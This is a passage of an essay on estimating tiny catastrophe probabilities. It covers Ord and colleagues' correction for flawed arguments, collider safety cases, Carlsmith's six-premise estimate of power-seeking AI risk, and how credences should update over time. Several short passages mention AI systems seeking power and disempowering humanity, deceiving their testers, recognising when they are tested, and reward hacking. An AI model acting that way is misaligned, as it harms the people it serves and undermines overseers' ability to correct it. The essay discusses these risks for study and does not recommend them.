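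Ord and colleagues argue that she still shouldn't put the chance at 1 in a billion. The physicists have worked out how likely the disaster is if their argument is sound. But they may have made a mistake, and the chance of a serious mistake in a long technical report is much higher than 1 in a billion.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The overall chance is:

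P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first half of the sum is the report's figure of 1 in a billion multiplied by 0.999, the chance that the argument is sound, which gives slightly less than 1 in a billion. The second half is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

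Almost all of that total comes from the second half. If the experiment did destroy the Earth, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the physicists' argument had been flawed. The formula also applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, because that conclusion is guaranteed only if everything in the report is right.

The correction hardly affects ordinary probabilities. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, a reported 10% would become 9.99%.

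Ord and colleagues point out that if the physicists overestimated the danger, their figure of 1 in a billion was too high by at most 1 in a billion, whereas if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the report was too low by a factor of a million. The reasoning works in reverse for an argument that disaster is almost certain. Sempere once met someone who put the chance of doom from AI by 2070 at 96%. Sempere thinks that the higher such an estimate is, the more people should move it towards 50% to allow for things nobody has thought of.

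### How often careful people are wrong

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that the chance of a flaw is at least 1 in 1,000. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One estimate, from a statistical model, is that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. About 62% of retractions from 1982 to 2002 were for honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Journals also leave many flawed papers in print.

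Hospital staff do simple calculations that patients' lives may depend on. Studies typically found errors in about 5% of the drugs they gave, and 15% to 40% of those errors were in the dose, so staff got the dose wrong roughly 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that people who calculate risks are more careful, and suggest a rate of 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations.

None of these figures comes from physics, and working on a busy hospital ward isn't much like doing theoretical research. They are good evidence that the chance of a flaw is far above 1 in a billion, but weak evidence that it is close to 1 in 1,000.

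Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies which bodies matter and where they are, and calculations that use both. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

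All three have failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm.

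Repeating the calculation would probably catch a slip in the units, but anyone who used Kelvin's physics would have repeated his mistake. Even several reviewers can miss something simple. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, blew apart in a test. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes the director of the laboratory that built the magnet, who was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had overlooked a simple balance of forces.

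A more sophisticated argument isn't always safer to rely on either. *Innovation dilemma suggests that 'better' models are not always better* (Zyga, 2017) reports the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's finding that a new, more accurate model may also be more likely to contain an error. For very rare disasters, that extra chance of error can matter more than the extra accuracy.

### What a failed argument leaves behind

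There is much less evidence about the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which matters just as much. The table keeps the reported 1 in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and changes only this last number:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 990 million |

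In the last row, a flaw makes the disaster ten times as likely, but correcting for the possibility of a flaw adds only about 1% to the reported probability. So the thousandfold increase in Ord and colleagues' example depends on how likely they assume the disaster is if the argument is flawed. They chose that number for illustration and acknowledge that it is generally the hardest one to estimate.

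If an argument that a disaster is very unlikely turns out to be wrong, the sceptic should go back to her prior, the probability she would have given without the argument. She shouldn't conclude that nobody knows anything and so the chance must be 50%, because a mistake in an argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a 1 in a billion chance of collapsing today, and a colleague finds an error in her working. Very few bridges collapse on any given day, so people can still cross.

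If she thought the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance before she read the physicists' report, she should now put it at about 1 in a million. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower her estimate by a factor of about a thousand at most, however small the probability it gives. If she had started at 1 in 100 million, she could more or less accept the report's figure.

The prior is only a rough guide to the risk when an argument is flawed, because some flaws change the risk more than others. If the physicists misprinted a number or got a total twice as large as it should be, the disaster is still about as unlikely as they said. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong by a factor of two to four, and the error killed a man but did not ignite the atmosphere. If the underlying theory is wrong, the sceptic may have to set the probability higher than her prior, because she may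 have based her prior on the same theory.

Some people have worried that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. Only a specific mechanism would make one choice look more dangerous than the other.

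In *Unknown unknowns*, the philosopher Robert Crease (2016) objects to a cruder version of the argument, a poet's claim that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world in some way nobody has thought of. Crease distinguishes probabilities established by observation, such as those of coin tosses, from "fictive" ones derived from unproven assumptions, and thinks it would be foolish to act on the second kind. He is right that "you never know" is not evidence of danger. But a calculated 1 in a billion chance of an unprecedented disaster can rely on untested assumptions too, so his rule would also stop people from acting on many reassuring numbers.

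Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, and only a 10% chance that the right answer is 1 in a million, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure. This calculation again assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the physicists are wrong.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

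Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes protons together at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and slowly consume the planet. Einstein's theory of gravity implies that the collider is far too weak to make one, but some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it.

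Johnson, a legal scholar, describes how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists announced that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that on certain assumptions CERN's Large Hadron Collider could. CERN responded in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate almost immediately, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 a respected physicist questioned whether black holes would evaporate, and CERN commissioned another analysis. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), notes that one of CERN's committees then called the new safety case "proof".

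Suspicion is fair when people keep changing their reasons but never their conclusion. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked in its theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later told *Physics World* that there was no scientific motivation for such reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the same argument settles the matter every time, and it is a good argument.

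The argument is that collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have already happened in nature without causing a disaster. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 30 billion trillion of them had at least as much energy as the collider's collisions, equivalent to running its whole programme about 100,000 times. A separate calculation, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), gives 60 billion trillion. The two estimates are close enough to rule out a large arithmetic error, but their agreement can't show that cosmic rays are a fair comparison.

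Cosmic-ray collisions differ from the collider's in one respect. A cosmic ray hits something standing still, so anything the collision creates flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's protons meet head-on, so they could create a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this problem using three arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails:

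1. The black holes would evaporate. If ordinary particles can make a black hole, it should be able to decay into ordinary particles again, probably within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If they didn't evaporate, most would have an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, however fast they were going, and both are still here.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would still be harmless. How fast they grew would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to live. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense dead stars that astronomers know have lasted a billion years or more.

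The two ranges in the third argument overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star, so any error would probably overstate the danger. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues praise the use of several independent arguments, because one can still hold if another fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Arguments that share an assumption usually give less protection, because they can all fail if that assumption is wrong.

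Here, however, a shared assumption strengthens the first two arguments. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating. Ellis and colleagues point out that both processes depend on very similar principles of quantum physics. If those principles are wrong, the black hole probably won't evaporate, but it probably won't lose its charge either, and then the second argument holds.

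Ord and colleagues still concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so if the public would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

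In their article, Ord and colleagues work out how low two hard-to-estimate numbers would have to be for the collider to be worth the risk. The Oxford Martin School later summarised the article as showing that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates, although Giddings and Mangano had never estimated the probability of a disaster and Ord and colleagues don't settle on one either.

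A physicist could reasonably put the second number well below 0.15%. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake, the disaster would still require extra dimensions of a suitable size and a black hole that the collider could make, that lost its charge without evaporating, and that grew rapidly. Anyone who gives that combination a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 meets the limit in the example. But Ord and colleagues' complaint that nobody had openly defended such a figure was fair.

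Anders Sandberg, one of the three authors, seems to have been fairly relaxed about black holes. In an October 2008 blog post, *It is hard not to write satire*, he wrote that the three of them were "emphatically not against the LHC", and that he thought Mangano had fixed the black hole argument. Sandberg was discussing a different fear, that the liquid helium which cools the collider would explode. He counted about seven independent arguments against this. He calculated that if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all seven would fail was 1 in 10²¹ (a billion trillion).

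That calculation holds only if the seven arguments are almost perfectly independent. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that some shared mistake defeats them all, the chance of failure is about 1 in a million, and adding more arguments of the same kind won't reduce it. It would still be reasonable to dismiss the exploding helium, because its prior probability was very low.

The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but that would almost certainly have happened even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in a million. Its safety case would not automatically cover a more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, redid the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

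### Flaws that somebody found

The safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, did contain mistakes. The collider began running in 2000, and people feared it might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of itself. An influential 1999 paper by Arnon Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

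Their argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out. The physicist Adrian Kent had made much the same point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calling even a 1 in a million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

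*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) also found that Dar and colleagues had misread their own result. They had calculated an upper limit on the risk, so the true risk could be anywhere up to that limit. They wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but if the true risk were as high as their limit allowed, a run of that length would probably destroy the Earth.

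In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the argument for safety. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but as with the planets in the previous section, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than 1 in a trillion a year, a stricter limit than Dar and colleagues had given. The correction therefore gave people no reason to be more afraid.

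Some very small probability estimates have no argument behind them. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than 3 in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found no estimate like this in the scientists' report. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought the figure was far too high and suggested that Compton had made it up.

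### One if after another

Another common way to reach a low probability is to list everything that would have to go wrong. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Glashow and Wilson, who listed four unlikely "ifs" about strangelets and concluded that if all of them held, "there just might be a problem".

Kent divides the same disaster into five steps. Strange matter would have to be stable, and so would lumps of it with a negative charge. The collider would have to be able to make these lumps, and they would have to survive as they slowed down in ordinary matter. They would then have to absorb atomic nuclei in a runaway reaction.

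Someone who found the whole story far-fetched might give each of the five steps a 1% chance, which multiplies to 1 in 10 billion. But Kent points out that if the first three steps were true, the last two would be plausible. Raising those two to 50% each gives 1 in 4 million, which is 2,500 times higher.

When people multiply steps, each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. The answer is also very sensitive to small changes that apply to every step:

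| Probability of each step | Probability that all six happen |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Two people might both call a step "fairly likely" and think they agree, when one means 60% and the other means 80%. If the disaster requires six such steps, the first person's estimates give it about a 1 in 20 chance and the second's give it about 1 in 4.

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

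| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
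| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith warned readers not to take his 5% total too seriously. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated 5% as a minimum, and thought a percentage point or two should probably be added for catastrophes that didn't fit all six premises. He later more than doubled the 5% estimate.

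### Is multiplying steps a fallacy?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low number the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, according to the Alignment Forum's page on the *multiple stage fallacy*, is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which made his chance of winning at most about 2%.

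By late March, Trump had got through four of the stages. If he still had a 50% chance at each of the other two, his chance of winning the nomination was 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has won four unlikely victories is probably stronger than people thought, so the estimate of his chances at the next stage should go up. Silver's original 2% may still have been reasonable, since plenty of people were surprised.

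Yudkowsky also objects that people who list the steps on one route often leave out other routes to the same result. He adds that they tend to avoid giving any step a very high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. He advises against using the method at all.

Carlsmith had anticipated these complaints. His fifth premise, that AI systems would go on to disempower everybody, is a good test of the first complaint. He assumes that by then AI systems would already have done $1 trillion of damage, probably after smaller accidents that people hadn't dealt with properly. A reader who pictures today's governments instead might expect them to regain control in time. Carlsmith allowed for this when he gave the premise 40%, but it is hard to tell whether he allowed for it enough, because people struggle to imagine how much events that haven't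 happened would change their minds.

To check whether the number of steps mattered, he also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he admitted, this is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking about the six-premise version.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that future doctors will revive people whose bodies have been frozen. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He also pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure. But businesses can count how many people get through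 each stage, which nobody can do for the end of the world.

Sempere felt pressure in his social circle to treat Carlsmith's method as discredited. He argues that AI causing a great catastrophe and AI then causing human extinction are separate events, so a forecaster should estimate them separately. His compromise gives some weight to the method being biased and some to the risk really being low. For example, if a sceptic thought the two equally likely, and would put the risk at 5% if the method was sound and 20% if it was biased, her overall estimate would be 12.5%.

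The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing different ways for something to happen can just as easily push an estimate up. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster, and each really has a 1% chance of causing it. The chance that at least one does is just under 10%. If somebody gives each route 5% because 1% sounds overconfident, the estimate rises to about 40%.

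Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a disaster is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, and it gives the right answer if the numbers are right. Someone who guesses the final number directly may never think about the steps, and so may overlook how much has to go wrong.

Sempere suggests asking what answer a model gives, whether the model is roughly right, and how likely the disaster is if it isn't, which amounts to Ord and colleagues' formula. Carlsmith's original estimate, based on six premises, was 5%. Suppose there is a 70% chance that those premises describe the problem well. If the risk is 15% when they don't, the overall risk is 8%; if it is 1%, the overall risk is about 4%. Both are fairly close to 5%, so doubts about the argument matter much less here than they did for a risk of 1 in a billion.

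The sceptic's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is about fifty times lower than Carlsmith's. To reach it by giving all six of his premises the same probability, she would have to put each at about 32%. If she accepted five of his figures and changed only the third, she would have to cut it from 40% to less than 1%. The third premise is that AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still seem attractive to use, so she would have to be more than 99% sure that this is false.

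## How should a sceptic's belief change as time passes?

However the sceptic reaches her estimate, she will have to keep revising it as AI models improve, more people give warnings, and most years pass without a disaster.

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a pattern he had noticed in other people and himself. When a company releases a better AI model and people try it, many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But if they had expected a model this good, they learned little from its release and should have been nearly as worried the day before.

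### Today's estimate and later ones

A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later, with each one weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Yudkowsky derives this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be the disaster and E a piece of news that may or may not arrive:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is her credence now. P(H|E) is the credence she will hold if the news arrives, and P(H|not E) is the one she will hold if it doesn't.

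Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 and won't take it more seriously until a journal such as *Nature* publishes the argument. Carlsmith asks how likely she thinks that is. Her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise her credence to 2%, that possibility alone adds 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, to the average. Her credence should therefore already be at least 0.2%, which is twice her stated upper limit of 0.1%.

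The rule also limits how much more worried she can expect to become. Suppose her credence is 1%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will reach 10% some day. Even if it drops to zero in every other case, the average is 20% × 10%, or 2%, which is double what she claims to believe. The most she can consistently allow is a 10% chance of reaching 10%. In general, if her credence is c and she gives a probability of q to its growing x-fold, then:

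q × xc ≤ c, so q ≤ 1/x

She should therefore never think there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that her credence will double, or more than a 1 in 10 chance that it will grow tenfold. These limits apply even to temporary rises. If she planned to record her credence when it first reached 10%, or at the end of her life if it never did, the average of the values she might record would still have to be 1%.

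Among 1,000 unrelated claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten are true. If the probability assigned to 200 of them rose to 10% at some point, and that figure was right, about 20 of those 200 would be true, which is more than the ten or so in the whole set.

A sceptic who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 should expect at most a 1 in 10 chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%. It may already have reached 1% when she heard about the alarmed specialists, but that is consistent only if the news surprised her. Evidence that raises a small probability tenfold must be about ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it can't have had much more than a 10% chance of appearing if the danger isn't real. If she would have said beforehand that some specialists were bound to be alarmed, then either the news is weaker evidence than she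 thinks or 1 in 1,000 was too low. The second explanation is quite likely if she gave that number only because someone pressed her for one.

The limits are much tighter for smaller numbers. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at 1 in 5 million, and later called even that too generous. Anyone who holds that figure should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If he thinks it more likely than not that the next AI model will be very impressive, then seeing one can at most double his estimate, to 1 in 2.5 million. (Thorstad also doubts that anyone can estimate this risk by a sound method, which Carlsmith suspects is their main disagreement.)

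### Changes that she can see coming

The averaging rule applies only to the average of a person's possible future credences, so she can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. People often think the rule forbids this, because she would already have made any change she could predict. But someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is zero.

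A sceptic who thinks a disaster is unlikely should generally expect to become calmer as evidence comes in, because she expects the evidence to support what she already believes. For AI, Carlsmith lists things that might reassure her: progress could stall, researchers could learn to understand what happens inside the models, or tests could find no sign of deception or reward hacking. (Tests have already found plenty of reward hacking, so the last of these is no longer possible.) If she expects to become more worried every year, her present estimate of the risk may be too low.

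People who expect to become more worried about a risk aren't always underestimating it now, as an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace shows. Some people in a boat on a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. They also know that if there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile ahead. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and their estimate will fall to zero. They can therefore predict that they will probably be more worried in a mile, but the average of their possible future estimates is still 8%.

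Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build extremely capable AI, and a 1% chance that it will destroy humanity if they do. She now puts the overall risk at 0.8%, and her estimate should rise gradually towards 1% as progress continues. But if she sees the progress she predicted and jumps to 50%, that progress alone can't explain the jump. She would also need evidence that extremely capable AI is more dangerous than she thought.

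This only works if such evidence arrives late. If people in the boat could hear a big waterfall from a long way off, silence would reassure them well before they reached the place where it might be. Carlsmith thinks some dangers from AI may give little warning and others may give a lot, so anyone who relies on the river example has to say which kind they mean.

### Forecasting from a distance

A person can also break the averaging rule by failing to imagine the future she is forecasting. In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI model a few years away will be frighteningly intelligent. If it is, he will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His estimate now should be:

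80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

But today the model is only an idea. He puts his worry at 20% if it turns out to be frighteningly intelligent and 10% if it doesn't. He gives those cases chances of 80% and 20%, so his overall worry is 80% × 20% + 20% × 10%, or 18%. With the model in front of him, he would answer 50% instead of 20% for the first case, and using that answer now would raise the total to 42%.

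Somebody could, in principle, make money from this. He would agree today to sell, if the frightening model arrives, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, and he would accept $30 for it, because he expects to value the ticket at only $20. When the model does arrive, he finds that he values it at $50 and has to hand it over for $30. (It would be hard to collect on a bet about the end of the world, but the same mistake could cost him money on other subjects.)

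Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% had the same fault, since it implied more confidence that humanity would survive dangerously capable AI than he expected to feel once such AI existed. He gave such AI a 65% chance of existing by 2070. If he had expected to put the risk at 20% when it arrived, for example, the averaging rule would have required an overall estimate of at least 65% × 20%, or 13%.

The sceptic can do the same check on her own estimate. She can pick the development that would worry her most, estimate how likely it is, and then estimate what probability she would give the catastrophe if that development occurred. Her overall estimate can't consistently be lower than the product of these two probabilities.

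### Which self to believe

The check works only if the sceptic's later estimate is better than her present one. If she becomes frightened when she meets a powerful AI, she may be overestimating the danger, like the passenger with a phobia of flying.

Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, whether that self's reaction to the technology is a reason to be more afraid now or less. But he notes that people get used to things quickly. An AI model that passes a coding interview may seem less alarming than they had imagined, because it exists in the ordinary world alongside everyday problems such as back pain. So later calm could be as misleading as later fear.

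One of Carlsmith's own examples counts against trusting later reactions. In 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the paper, he felt it was more likely that he was living in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have said that somebody would very probably build something like this, and a friend had told him as much. He concluded that his gut feeling should not have changed.

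The sceptic can use the averaging rule to find out that her present estimate doesn't fit with the one she expects to hold later, but not to decide which of the two to correct. For that, she has to ask what she will know later that she doesn't know now. The nervous passenger will have learned nothing new about aircraft when she boards. Someone who watches an advanced AI system at work might learn whether its makers can correct it and what it does when nobody is checking, and those are good reasons to change an estimate. If the only difference is that the system is in front of her, she has no new evidence about AI, though she may have learned that she never took her own forecast seriously.

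Very small probabilities cause a different difficulty. Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says 1 in 10⁵⁰, then thinks again and says 1 in 10⁴⁰. Her second estimate is ten billion times her first, and by the rule she should have been almost certain that she would never make such an increase. This doesn't show that she reasons badly, because she never had a settled probability and meant both numbers only as a "no".

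The rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything her evidence implies and who changes her credence only when she learns something new. Real people also change their minds by thinking for longer. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, which might explain why Carlsmith's worry rises and falls from day to day.

Like the potato figures, the sceptic's 1 in 1,000 was an answer to someone who demanded a number. It is less absurd than they are, but she still shouldn't defend it just to be consistent. Someone who once said 1 in 5 million and now finds 20% more reasonable may be tempted to settle on a figure below 20%, because so large a change looks irrational. Carlsmith advises people in this position to say "oops" and adopt the better estimate. He has more than doubled his own figure since 2021, but he isn't sure he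 learned enough in that time to justify the change, and thinks his earlier estimate may simply have been wrong.

### People who are nearly certain of disaster

The same bound applies to someone who is nearly certain of doom, because her credence in survival is very low. If she puts doom at 99.99%, she puts survival at 0.01%. Raising that to 1% would be a hundredfold increase, so she can allow at most a 1% chance that she will ever do so. The acquaintance of Sempere's who put doom at 96% had to think it at least 92% likely that he would never come down to even odds.

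The 1/x limit applies only to increases, so a sceptic has to apply it to whichever outcome seems unlikely. A credence can easily have a better than even chance of halving. For example, someone at 10% might have a 60% chance of dropping to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, so their expected credence is still 10%.

Both sides also break the averaging rule when they treat every possible result as support for their view. Yudkowsky's example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because a witch was supposed to try to seem virtuous. Someone who saw only one trial might not notice the problem, but Spee had seen enough to know that no answer could have helped her.

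A worried person does the same if she counts an AI model's bad behaviour as evidence of danger and its good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something. Good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety, since models can sometimes tell when people are testing them, but it can't be evidence of danger if bad behaviour is too. A sceptic makes the same mistake if she treats a year without accidents as proof that the technology is safe and a year with accidents as proof that people catch problems in time. Carlsmith remembers a worried researcher saying offhand in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. But if some empirical results can justify more concern, others must be able to justify less.

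### What quiet years prove

Suppose the sceptic has a 10% credence that a danger is real. If it is real, it has a 5% chance of striking each year, and if it isn't, it will never strike. Ten years then pass without a disaster.

If the danger is real, each year has a 95% chance of being quiet, so the chance of ten quiet years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, compared with 100% if the danger isn't real. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.6. Multiplying the sceptic's initial odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 0.6 to 9, so her credence falls from 10% to about 6%.

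She could have predicted most of this at the start. There was a 96% chance that nothing would happen and her belief would fall to about 6%, and a 4% chance that the disaster would happen and her belief would rise to 100%. The weighted average of those is 10%, as the rule requires. She should expect a slow decline with a danger of this type, and it doesn't show that she was wrong to start at 10%.

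How fast her credence should fall depends on how often the danger was supposed to strike:

| Chance of disaster each year, if the danger is real | Credence after 10 quiet years | Credence after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 6% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1.2% | About 1 in 630,000 |

All three rows start at 10%. Ten quiet years almost refute someone who warned of a 20% annual risk, and hardly touch someone who warned of 1%. So before she counts a quiet decade against the people who gave a warning, the sceptic needs to know what they predicted. (The calculation is for disasters that people would survive to record. Quiet years say even less about extinction, for the reason that the example of the hundred planets showed.)

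The table also assumes that the danger is the same every year. If the danger grows with the technology, the early years were likely to be quiet whether or not it is real. Ten quiet years in which AI systems were too weak to do much damage are therefore poor evidence about whether more powerful systems are safe.

### "They warned last time and nothing happened"

Alexander's essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is about this problem. In its example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and his doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe. He takes it and is fine. She gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and he takes both doses without harm. By now he thinks she is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

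The doctor told the patient that some dose would kill him, that she didn't know which, and that it might be the next one. She never said that it would be 100 milligrams. Alexander argues that a warning like this isn't a failed prediction when the patient survives.

If a feared catastrophe hasn't happened yet, that should count slightly against the fear. In another of his examples, people fear that Russia will respond with nuclear weapons if the United States sends Ukraine new arms. Suppose someone starts out thinking two theories equally likely, one that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear response and another that it has no chance. After three new weapons and no nuclear response, their confidence in the first theory should fall from 50% to 48.5%. People who conclude from those three weapons that the fear was foolish are treating very weak evidence as proof.

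Old false alarms are also poor evidence about something that may have changed since. Alexander thinks he relied on them too much in judging Joe Biden's health. Opponents had claimed in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia, good public performances seemed to refute them, and by 2024 Alexander had stopped listening. But he estimates that an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so the chance that Biden had developed it since 2022 was about 8%.

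Alexander applies this to AI. When legislators in California proposed safety tests for AI models slightly larger than any that existed at the time, opponents replied that people had feared smaller models too and had been wrong. He compares these opponents to the patient.

Alexander limits the argument to risks that rise over time or with each step, so it does not excuse every prophet of doom indefinitely. His counterexample is an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end American democracy if they win. Unlike poisoning, which becomes more likely as the dose rises, that outcome does not become more likely with each election. He would therefore start with a fixed chance per term and change it only when he learned something new.

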